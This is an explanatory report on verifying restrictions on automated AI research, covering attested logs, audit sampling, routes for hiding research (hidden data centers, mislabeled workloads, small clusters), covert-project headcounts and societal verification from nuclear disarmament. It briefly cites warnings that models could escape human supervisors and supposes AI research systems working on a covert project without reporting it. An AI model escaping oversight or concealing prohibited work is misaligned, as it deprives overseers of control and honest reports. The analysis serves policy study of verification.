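# Whistleblowers, citizens and intelligence agencies as detectors of hidden AI research

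## What the logs miss and who might notice it

In automated AI research, AI systems build better AI systems by writing the code for experiments, running them, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and split the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. AI's progress in engineering is fast and fairly well measured. The evidence on taste is less clear, and the findings IFP cites come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, an organization that tests AI models, has AI doing more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. It is uncertain whether partial automation has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest it has,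 but those of Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

The case for restricting this work rests on what a large speedup might do. IFP warns that offensive capabilities in hacking or biology could arrive before defenses against them, that models could escape the control of the few humans still supervising them, and that one company's private models could become far more capable than everyone else's. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development.

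Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) for banning some research as well as controlling chips, because better algorithms and data let a developer get more from the same chips. His model is a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments are a long way from signing anything like it. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, but these have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military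 SI* reports that no written statement recorded the agreement.

### What attested logging records

If states did sign such an agreement, it could require data centers to keep attested logs. These are records of what AI systems and chips do, signed by hardware or software so that outsiders can detect tampering. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the events worth recording for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). They include incoming and outgoing messages, tool use, permission checks, access to credentials, memory updates and network requests. Most agents today write these events to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite.

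Two techniques make the record harder to fake. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint alone. An operator can therefore hand over fingerprints now and keep the data private until it is required to produce data that match them. The other is remote attestation, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as cryptographic proof that a distant machine is running specific, unmodified code. Harack (2026) cautions in *AI Verification* that the commercial version, confidential computing, was never meant to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

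*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and hash everything that passes. An auditor later picks records at random, and the operator has to supply the originals for checking in a secure facility. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $k$ records, the chance of catching at least one false record is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data center handles.

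That figure depends on $p$, which is a share of the records that exist. A machine without a tap produces no records, so research on it leaves $p$ at zero, and the formula then gives zero for any number of checks. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared computing resources fully outside their scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also separates accounting for everything that known data centers do from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. According to IFP, technical checks can work only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers.

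Off-log AI research is restricted research that leaves no true entry in the attested logs. Some of it runs on undeclared machines. Some happens in people's heads, on whiteboards, in meetings, or through work for a laboratory abroad. Some runs on a declared machine under a false description that carries a genuine signature.

Some AI chips are unaccounted for and could be used for hidden research. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They also compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on policing monitored facilities than on finding unmonitored ones. In their analysis, finding hidden capacity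 is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computing power.

Research done off the logs can still show up in them later, because a covert project that develops a better training method may want to use it on a large declared cluster, where most of the computing power is. Scher proposes reviewing the code of declared training runs for methods that nobody has published or registered. The review fails if the violator has enough hidden chips to do the training in secret too.

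### Five steps from violation to exposure

For everything that stays off the logs, detection depends on people. It takes five steps:

1. The project leaves a trace, such as a purchase, a new power line, or a researcher who changes jobs and won't say where.
2. Someone notices the trace and suspects what it means. An electrician who wires a server hall has seen the evidence, but may take it for an ordinary server hall.
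3. That person reports it to someone able to act, despite loyalty, fear or plain doubt.
4. The recipient believes the report, or at least takes it seriously enough to investigate.
5. Investigators confirm it while other states still have time to respond.

Confirming a suspected violation falls mainly to the verification authority, the body that receives evidence, inspects and reports on compliance under an agreement. Timing matters as much as proof. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for a warning that is very likely to come, and to come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

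Each step depends on the one before it, so the chances multiply. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, a figure invented for illustration, a single witness would expose the project about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). More witnesses make it more likely that someone notices and reports the project. They help much less with the last two steps, where one skeptical government or one refusal to allow access can stop every report.

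### Insiders, citizens and intelligence agencies

Three groups could take the second step. An insider is anyone who has direct knowledge of part of a covert project through their work. This includes far more people than the researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions data center operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors, and says that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would probably involve many personnel. Insiders can know that an unlogged machine exists. They can also know the real purpose of a logged job, which no signature can establish. An insider who deliberately reports a violation to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

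Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs useful against every kind of violation they examine, including sabotaging the logging equipment. They are less sure how well such programs would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and a state can keep the team small, vet it and watch it. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might physically or digitally cut its employees off from the verifying authority. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews to get around this.

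Citizens and outside analysts have no inside access, but they can see construction, cooling equipment, power connections, permits and scientific papers. Societal verification means checking treaty compliance through reports by citizens, professionals and civil society, in addition to official inspectors and instruments. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The catalog covered only large sites, and those sites were not hiding. Even so, Epoch AI concedes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some facilities are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A project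 that was trying to hide would be even harder to find.

Intelligence agencies can look in places that whistleblowers and citizens can't. They use national technical means, which are a state's own systems for checking another state's compliance, such as satellites and signal interception. They also recruit human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, adds power grid analysis and cyber operations against developers, data centers and chip makers. None of these methods needs the suspected state's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But at the fourth step, other governments have trouble checking evidence whose origin is secret.

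Agencies also have less to find when they look for AI research than when they look for a weapons program. Scher points out that only the data centers and chips have a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

### Scher's catalog of 28 mechanisms

Scher's paper is the most direct treatment of the problem so far because it covers how to verify a ban on research itself. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project would have excellent security and perhaps secret data centers, and the authorities might not know it exists. Established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are very capable but visible and generally law-abiding. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources may act out of ideology, and Scher expects them to progress slowly unless they find a new paradigm.

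He then catalogs 28 mechanisms. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five apply to declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. The other eight are for covert projects. In his order of priority, they are whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets, intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants and inspections, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, and sting operations.

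Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. This is an informal judgment; he did not measure how often any of the mechanisms works. His list ranks them by weighing cost against benefit, so whistleblower programs rank high partly because they are cheap and quick to set up. Even the best of the eight methods may fail most of the time. The RAND paper also describes whistleblower programs as nearly ready to use, but rates their effectiveness, and that of intelligence work, as unclear. RAND's assessment seems safer until there is evidence from comparable secrets.

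Scher considers a secret data center the hardest problem. A violator could use it to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research. Until those systems are good enough, the violator also needs human experts, and each one is a possible witness. After that, computing power can replace the experts, leaving few possible witnesses beyond the people who build, supply, run and command the site.

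Criminalizing the research would change who is left to witness it. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Those who carried on in private would have chosen to break the law, which makes them less likely whistleblowers than the employees of today's laboratories. A state project may have more willing whistleblowers, because a government can assign people who never wanted to work on it.

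### Which evasions need the most witnesses

Some ways of evading the logs require more people to know than others. The comparison below runs roughly from the most witnesses to the fewest. It is a judgment based on the jobs each way requires, not a count.

| Route | Who is likely to know something | What the attested logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center | Builders, suppliers, technicians, operators, researchers, the officials who pay for it | Nothing |
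| Work sent abroad | Researchers and managers at home, operators and perhaps officials in the host country | Nothing at home |
| Mislabeled workloads on declared machines | The people who design the work, describe it and answer the auditors | A signed entry with a false description |
| A few people on small machines | The participants, and perhaps colleagues or family | Nothing |

A hidden data center involves the largest number of people, but most of them know only that there is a building with a lot of equipment in it. The research team is smaller and knows more. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though these lists probably leave out construction and supply staff. Concealment can also increase the number of people involved, because a site built underground to hide it from satellites costs more and needs more accomplices than an ordinary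 one.

Sending the work abroad divides the witnesses between two countries. If the host country has not joined the agreement, its technicians may be breaking no law and have no reason to report anything. The researchers who travel or collaborate know more, and intelligence agencies look for traces like their movements and messages.

Mislabeling takes fewer people, and each of them knows exactly what is going on. It is also the only route where a tip and the logs reinforce each other. An auditor who samples at random needs thousands of checks to find a rare false record, but only one if an insider names the job. The operator cannot swap in different data unnoticed, because it has already handed over the fingerprint.

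Hidden research is hardest for people to detect when only a handful of researchers do it on small machines, and the computing needs of research do not rule this out. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took less than the computing power of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. He regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to reach the frontier eventually has to test at scale, which requires more chips and probably means more people know about the work.

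## How many chips and people a covert project needs

A covert project matters to other states when it is big enough to produce something the agreement is meant to prevent. That could be a single training method that makes later models much cheaper to build, a model near the frontier, or a research program that overtakes everyone who is complying. These goals require very different numbers of chips and people.

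### The computing behind 36 innovations

Scher takes the figure of eight H100 chips from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by his colleague Barnett. Barnett started with two models whose developers had published detailed accounts of their training: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or in the earlier models they build on. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. For each innovation, he read the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in the paper's experiments and the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

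The total computing an innovation takes and the number of chips it needs can differ widely. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that they work. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took almost no computing in total, but its developers tested it on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

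Barnett also tried a limit on total operations, equal to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half of the innovations met this limit, as with the limit of eight H100s. Scher puts the GPT-2 limit at around $10^{21}$ operations, which eight H100s could perform in about four days at 40 percent of their top speed. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, needed even less. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

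A laboratory that small would not break the chip rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities, so nobody would monitor the laboratory's chips, although its research might be illegal.

Barnett's estimates could be wrong in either direction. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether an idea holds up in larger models. His data also exclude the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason through problems. He has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The missing ones include six of the seven that took the most operations, so the true share needing more than eight H100s may be higher than half.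 On the other hand, these researchers had little reason to economize. A group with few chips would run smaller experiments and drop weak ideas sooner.

The computing requirements are also rising. Total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible computing, while hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. Eight chips, which were enough for many of the past decade's innovations, may therefore not be enough for the next ones.

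### Ideas that pay off more at scale

A project can also find an idea without getting its full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations made less than a twofold difference individually, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

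They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a low performance target and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage was about 350-fold. Their calculations showed a similar pattern for the Chinchilla recipe, which increases a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe together made up 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

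Scher cites this study to argue that covert researchers eventually need more chips, which is partly right. The benefits grow with scale, but some appear at smaller scales. The team estimates that the transformer already had a 77-fold advantage at the computing budgets of 2017, and its inventors discovered it on a single machine. A small hidden group could make a similar discovery, but it would need a large cluster to benefit fully. It might also have trouble recognizing the discovery's value, because such innovations can look modest in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues warn.

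The evidence is thin for frontier models. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. The results for large budgets are extrapolations, and the study doesn't cover innovations after 2023. Scher adds that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits frontier research, and that studies of automated research disagree about it.

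### Three reference scales

The table below describes a small, a medium and a large covert project. The numbers of chips and people are assumptions, made so that detection can be estimated for projects of specific sizes.

The power figures start from a formula that Epoch AI uses for AI supercomputers. It multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and network equipment, then by a factor for cooling and other overheads in the building. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives the H100's power as 700 watts. With an overhead factor of 1.1, each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts:

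$$700 \times 1.82 \times 1.1 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ watts}$$

| Scale | H100 equivalents | People who know | Power | Cost of the chips | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 20 | 0.14 MW | $3 million | 3 years |
| Medium | 10,000 | 500 | 14 MW | $300 million | 12 days |
| Large | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.4 GW | $30 billion | Under 3 hours, in theory |

The costs are based on the draft treaty's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The training times come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a weaker version of the H100. Some people doubt that figure. The same paper gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Training that model would take the medium project about four months and the small one 35 years.

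The small project could do serious research but could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time. Its 100 H100s match or exceed the hardware behind 20 of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives a hardware figure. His estimates for the published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which 100 H100s could perform in about 14 months at 40 percent of their top speed. Failed experiments would add to that, perhaps a lot. A facility of this size fits inside a 12-meter container, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume a slightly lower power draw of 1 kilowatt per chip.

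The medium project could also train large models. Barnett puts the hardware for training frontier models in 2025 at the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so the medium project's 10,000 chips are at the bottom of that range. The draft treaty bans any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations. At 40 percent of top speed, the medium project would reach that limit in three days and the small one in nine and a half months.

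The large project, with one million H100 equivalents, could train many models at once while AI systems ran experiments around the clock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million, so the project would use about 7 percent of it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for about one million chips, and a state would need to gather nearly all of those in one project. The project would need five times as much power as xAI's Colossus, once the largest AI supercomputer, which Epoch AI lists at 280 megawatts.

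The power figures in the table are too high for a project with recent chips, because newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,200 watts per chip, according to SemiAnalysis, so it saves power if it does more than 1.7 times the work of an H100. The draft treaty would ban research into more efficient chips, partly because they make a data center easier to hide.

Better algorithms could also let a smaller project do what only a bigger one can do now. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take 100 in a little over four years. The decline might be slower under the agreement, which would restrict the research that drives it. It might also be slower at very small computing budgets, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms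 improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade.

### Who is in on the secret

In the table, "people who know" are those who understand that the work breaks the agreement. A truck driver who delivers a crate of chips does not count, but a manager who falsifies the delivery record does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller facilities to employ fewer people but give no headcounts. The split below is also assumed.

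| Role | What they do | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Design, run and interpret experiments | 14 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Operators | Keep the machines running and replace parts | 2 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Builders | Construct or convert the site | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Chip suppliers | Buy, divert or ship the chips | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Power suppliers | Generate or connect the electricity | 0 | 10 | 500 |
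| Finance staff and officials | Approve and disguise the spending | 2 | 40 | 500 |
| Security staff | Vet people, guard the site and watch for leaks | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |

Author lists give a rough idea of how many researchers a project needs. The DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors and the technical report for Google's Gemini 1.5 has 1,135, according to the draft treaty. The medium project therefore has about as many researchers as the DeepSeek-V3 paper has authors, and the large one has nearly twice as many as the Gemini 1.5 report. These lists may include people who made minor contributions, and a secret project could probably manage with fewer.

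The number of people in the other roles depends more on the size of the site. A small project needs no construction, because its machines fit in an existing room or a container. It uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-size business, so the electricity company doesn't need to know about it. A large project needs as much electricity as a big power station produces, and someone has to arrange that supply without disclosing its purpose. It also needs an explanation for spending $30 billion on chips. Security staff add to the total too, because they usually learn something about the secret they guard.

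Researchers are the hardest of these people to replace. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and the group critical to frontier development at probably hundreds. It cites David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab in 2025 and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Far more people know something about the field. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

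A small project could therefore hire 14 good researchers without leaving a noticeable gap. The medium project's 200 would be 4 percent of the 5,000 people at the top companies, and the large project's 2,000 would be 40 percent. No state could quietly remove that many from public work. It would have to train new researchers, recruit less experienced ones, or use people who already work in secret. The field's small size also makes its members easier to track, at least while AI research still depends on them.

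### Knowing the purpose and seeing one piece

A medium or large project would involve many more people than the table counts. Managers can keep most of them from understanding the project by dividing it so that each person learns only what their own job requires, a practice called compartmentation.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows that a project can employ many people without telling most of them its purpose. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that it employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. At most a couple of thousand of them, less than 2 percent, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and its associated sites. Far more people built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*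 says that most workers in these secret cities had no idea what they were working on. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many people on the project found out when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima on the radio. Some people outside Los Alamos knew the purpose, so 2 percent is only a rough guide to how many knew.

An AI project would be harder to divide in this way. Very few people in 1944 could have guessed that a factory in Tennessee was making material for an atomic bomb, but a technician who installs thousands of AI chips today knows roughly what they are for. The technician may not know whether the site is declared, or whether the models running there are doing restricted research. A covert project can exploit that by posing as an ordinary commercial data center. The cover story would probably satisfy the construction and cooling crews, but not the researchers.

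People who know about only one part of a project can still be useful witnesses. A supplier may know how many chips arrived, and an electrician may know how much power the building can take. An investigator can compare both facts with what the state has declared, though neither proves a violation. The large project would have many such witnesses, but the small one might have almost none, because most of the people involved know about the whole project.

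More people work on a project over its lifetime than at any one time. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project by August 1945, nearly four times its peak employment. The main reason was turnover, which averaged 17 to 20 percent a month among construction workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, as people fell ill, found other jobs, or were fired for missing work. The totals in the table are for one point in time, so a covert project that lasts for years would also have former members who know about it. A state can limit their number by making it hard to leave, though people who cannot quit may have more reason to talk.

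### How automation changes the headcount

The researchers, whom Scher expects AI systems to replace eventually, are both the hardest people to recruit and the ones who know the most.

Most of the evidence on how close AI systems are to replacing researchers comes from the laboratories themselves. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. With five to seven days each, the models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. Anthropic also reports that, given the same amount of time, its models now beat humans at speeding up the training of an AI model. Both results are self-reported and cover individual tasks rather than a whole research program. They suggest that a covert project could already use AI systems to do more work with fewer researchers, but they do not show that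 it could do without researchers entirely.

If AI systems replaced all the researchers, the number of people who know about the project would fall from 20 to 6 in the small project, from 500 to 300 in the medium one, and from 10,000 to 8,000 in the large one. These numbers depend on the assumed split between roles. But automation should reduce the headcount by the largest proportion in small projects, because the number of people needed for physical jobs, like replacing broken parts and guarding the building, grows with the number of chips. AI systems might also take over some office work, such as monitoring the machines or managing the accounts, which would reduce the numbers further.

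A covert project that replaces human researchers with AI needs chips to run the AI, which means getting more chips or having fewer left for experiments. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, and that smaller models may run on consumer hardware. The project also needs a copy of a model that can do the research. If it has to develop or steal one, more people may find out about the project. A state that already has such a model on its own computers could avoid most of that risk.

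The hardest project to detect is therefore a small one that starts with a capable model and enough chips to run it. Unless the AI systems report the work, keeping it secret may depend on only half a dozen people. A project that begins with human researchers and automates later is easier to detect, because the researchers it no longer needs still know what they worked on.

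## Societal verification, from nuclear disarmament to data centers

Witnesses can expose a covert project only if they are willing to talk. To address this, some scholars of nuclear disarmament in the 1940s and 1950s proposed treaties that would oblige citizens to report on their own governments. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) revived the idea after the Cold War and gave it its present name. States have never tried it in a nuclear disarmament treaty, so the evidence for it is mostly argument, plus an old opinion poll and a few cases. Outside analysts who track data centers have a more substantial record, but they look at buildings and can't tell what research goes on inside.

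### Inspection by the people

The idea of societal verification goes back at least to 1946, when the physicist Leo Szilard published an essay on whether inspections could avert an arms race, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. Lewis Bohn wrote a RAND memorandum about it in 1956. Two years later Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, called it "inspection by the people."

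Bansak (2012) explains the reasoning behind societal verification in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ordinary inspections look for physical evidence, such as facilities, chemicals or seismic waves, and they fail when inspectors can't get access or their instruments aren't good enough. But the people who take part in a violation also know about it. A major violation would require many people, and Melman thought a leak from any one of them would be enough to stop a state from using a secret stockpile.

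The early proposals, which Rotblat collects, differ in how they would get people to report violations. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revision of the UN Charter under which anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and granting them and their families asylum, and no state could punish them, directly or indirectly. Szilard suggested in 1961 giving informants a million dollars, tax-free. The accused government would pay, and would get the money back if the information turned out to be wrong.

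Bohn wanted every participating government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicize these laws, and failing to do so would itself count as a major violation. Even if inspectors could not find a hidden weapon, they could easily check whether a government had told its citizens about their duty to report.

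Interest in societal verification faded during the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments watch each other without help from citizens.

### Why disarmament to zero needs witnesses

Rotblat was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He thought technical checks were already good enough to verify cuts down to a few percent of the arsenals of the early 1990s, but not to verify complete abolition. For other kinds of weapons, verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally acceptable. But in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that had hidden just a few could blackmail everyone else, so the error in technical checks would have to be very close to zero. He doubted they would ever be that accurate.

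Rotblat expected people to close the gap, because hiding an arsenal or building a new one takes many specialists and complex facilities. A government that planned to cheat would run a considerable risk that its own citizens would report it before it gained anything. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He also expected people to be more willing to report nuclear weapons than other weapons, because they associate nuclear war with the end of civilization.

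Rotblat wanted the treaty to require every member state to make it both a right and a civic duty, under its own law, to report secret weapons programs to an international authority. Such reporting would then no longer be treason.

He also wanted scientists to keep watch on their own profession. Watchdog organizations would maintain a register of scientists and engineers and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would look for new university projects without proper justification, projects that hired more young researchers than their stated purpose required, and large purchases of certain equipment.

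Rotblat states that the plan depends on governments trusting each other enough to negotiate abolition and on an international authority strong enough to enforce the treaty. He thought the end of the Cold War had brought both within reach.

### What people said they would do in 1958

Rotblat's evidence that people would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons is a 1958 poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates in six countries. In all six, respondents decisively favored making such reporting a citizen's duty. At least half said they would report an attempt themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing to do so than everyone else, at 84 percent against 69 percent.

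The higher figure comes from a small group, since scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 percent of the samples. Rotblat still considers the difference significant and regards scientists and engineers as the key group for citizen reporting. If the difference is real, it matters for AI research too, because the researchers understand the most about what a covert project is doing.

All six countries were democracies, and stated willingness is not conduct. Suppose that half of the people in any group really would report, and that each decided independently. Twenty people would then keep a secret about one time in a million:

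$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

Governments have hidden weapons programs much better than that. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) recounts that South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it revealed the program in 1993. Part of the explanation must be that pollsters ask random citizens, while weapons programs select and vet their staff. Telling a pollster that you would report your government also carries no risk. Rotblat's supporters could answer that South African scientists had no legal duty to report and nobody safe to report to. The poll can't settle this, because nobody has observed what people do when they have both a legal duty and someone safe to tell.

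### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons program in 1986, is the best-known person to expose such a program from the inside. He said at his trial that he wanted to force Israel to acknowledge the program and open it to inspection, so that it could disarm. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years and released him in April 2004. Rotblat, one of his defenders, lists him among people whom states punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law.

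Vanunu's case supports the claim that one person can reveal a program. He was a technician, so it also suggests that a watchdog should not limit itself to leading scientists. But Melman had expected a leak to thwart the violation, and Vanunu's did not. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though Mian and colleagues count it among the nine nuclear-armed states.

A leak might achieve more under an AI agreement than Vanunu's did. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his disclosure did not show that it had broken that treaty, and it gave inspectors no new right to enter. If a state had signed an agreement on AI research, other members could use a similar disclosure to demand an inspection. But Vanunu's prison sentence may still deter potential whistleblowers, and Mian and colleagues describe the history of individuals exposing nuclear weapons activities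 as limited.

### Phones, public data and the Rotblat clause

Societal verification became popular again around 2012, when Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, promoted it in speeches. Bansak quotes her suggestion that sensors in mobile phones could help detect treaty violations. If thousands of phones registered a tremor at nearly the same moment, for example, analysts could locate it and use other instruments to find out whether it was an earthquake or a nuclear test.

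Gottemoeller also cited a 2009 contest in which the US defense research agency DARPA put ten red weather balloons in visible places around the United States. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology located all of them in under nine hours by rewarding people for sightings and for recruiting others. This is strong evidence that a crowd can find something when everyone knows what it looks like and nobody is hiding it, but a covert data center meets neither condition.

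The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) took the idea further from its origins. The Initiative, a US organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, had assembled a working group of officials and technical experts. They redefined societal verification as states or international organizations using information that individuals and expert communities generate. Governments could observe what people already publish, such as photographs and social media posts, or mobilize people to produce new data. The group explicitly did not want to turn citizens into whistleblowers or amateur spies, partly because governments, not citizens, ultimately decide whether another state has complied.

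The new definition is easier for governments to accept, but it leaves out the people who know the most. Photographs and posts may reveal a new building but are much less likely to reveal that a team inside is testing a forbidden training method.

Mian and colleagues returned to the original version in 2017, while states were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige all citizens to report possible violations and protect those who did. They thought information from insiders and citizens would be especially important for exposing research and development, which is also where an AI agreement would most need help. The negotiators did not agree to the clause, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. Since even states willing to ban nuclear weapons did not accept a duty to report, the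 United States and China seem unlikely to accept one for AI.

### Closed societies, hoaxes and denunciation

Rotblat acknowledges the common view that citizen reporting would probably not work in a dictatorship, and tries to answer it with the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If Iraq joined the treaty, it would have to make reporting a legal duty and let the international authority open monitoring offices in the country. If it refused, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with sanctions and import controls.

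This reply works better for the decision to join than for what happens afterward. Once a state has joined, its police can still watch who walks into a monitoring office, and its government can punish an informant for some unrelated offense. A large power also risks less by refusing to join. Other states could sanction Iraq, but they would find it much harder to sanction the United States or China.

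A duty to report may also affect rivals unequally. If Americans could report more safely than Chinese citizens, the agreement would tend to expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. An American government might then reject the clause as a one-sided concession, and a Chinese government might reject it as an invitation to spy.

A government that planned to cheat could also flood the system with false reports to discredit it. Rotblat would ignore anonymous reports, investigate the good faith of named informants, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. He was also wary of large rewards, which might attract false claims. Ignoring anonymous reports would reduce false reports but also shut out honest insiders who are afraid to give their names. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes that information cannot always be validated while keeping its source anonymous.

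Many people would find it distasteful to inform on their colleagues. Rotblat compared this reluctance to the code that stops children from telling on their siblings, and noted that bullies benefit from such codes. He thought a law would remove the stigma, and that education could build a "loyalty to mankind" that extends loyalty to one's own country. He believed scientists already had some of this loyalty because their work crosses borders. Even if he was right, such attitudes take a long time to change, and an AI agreement might have to work within a few years.

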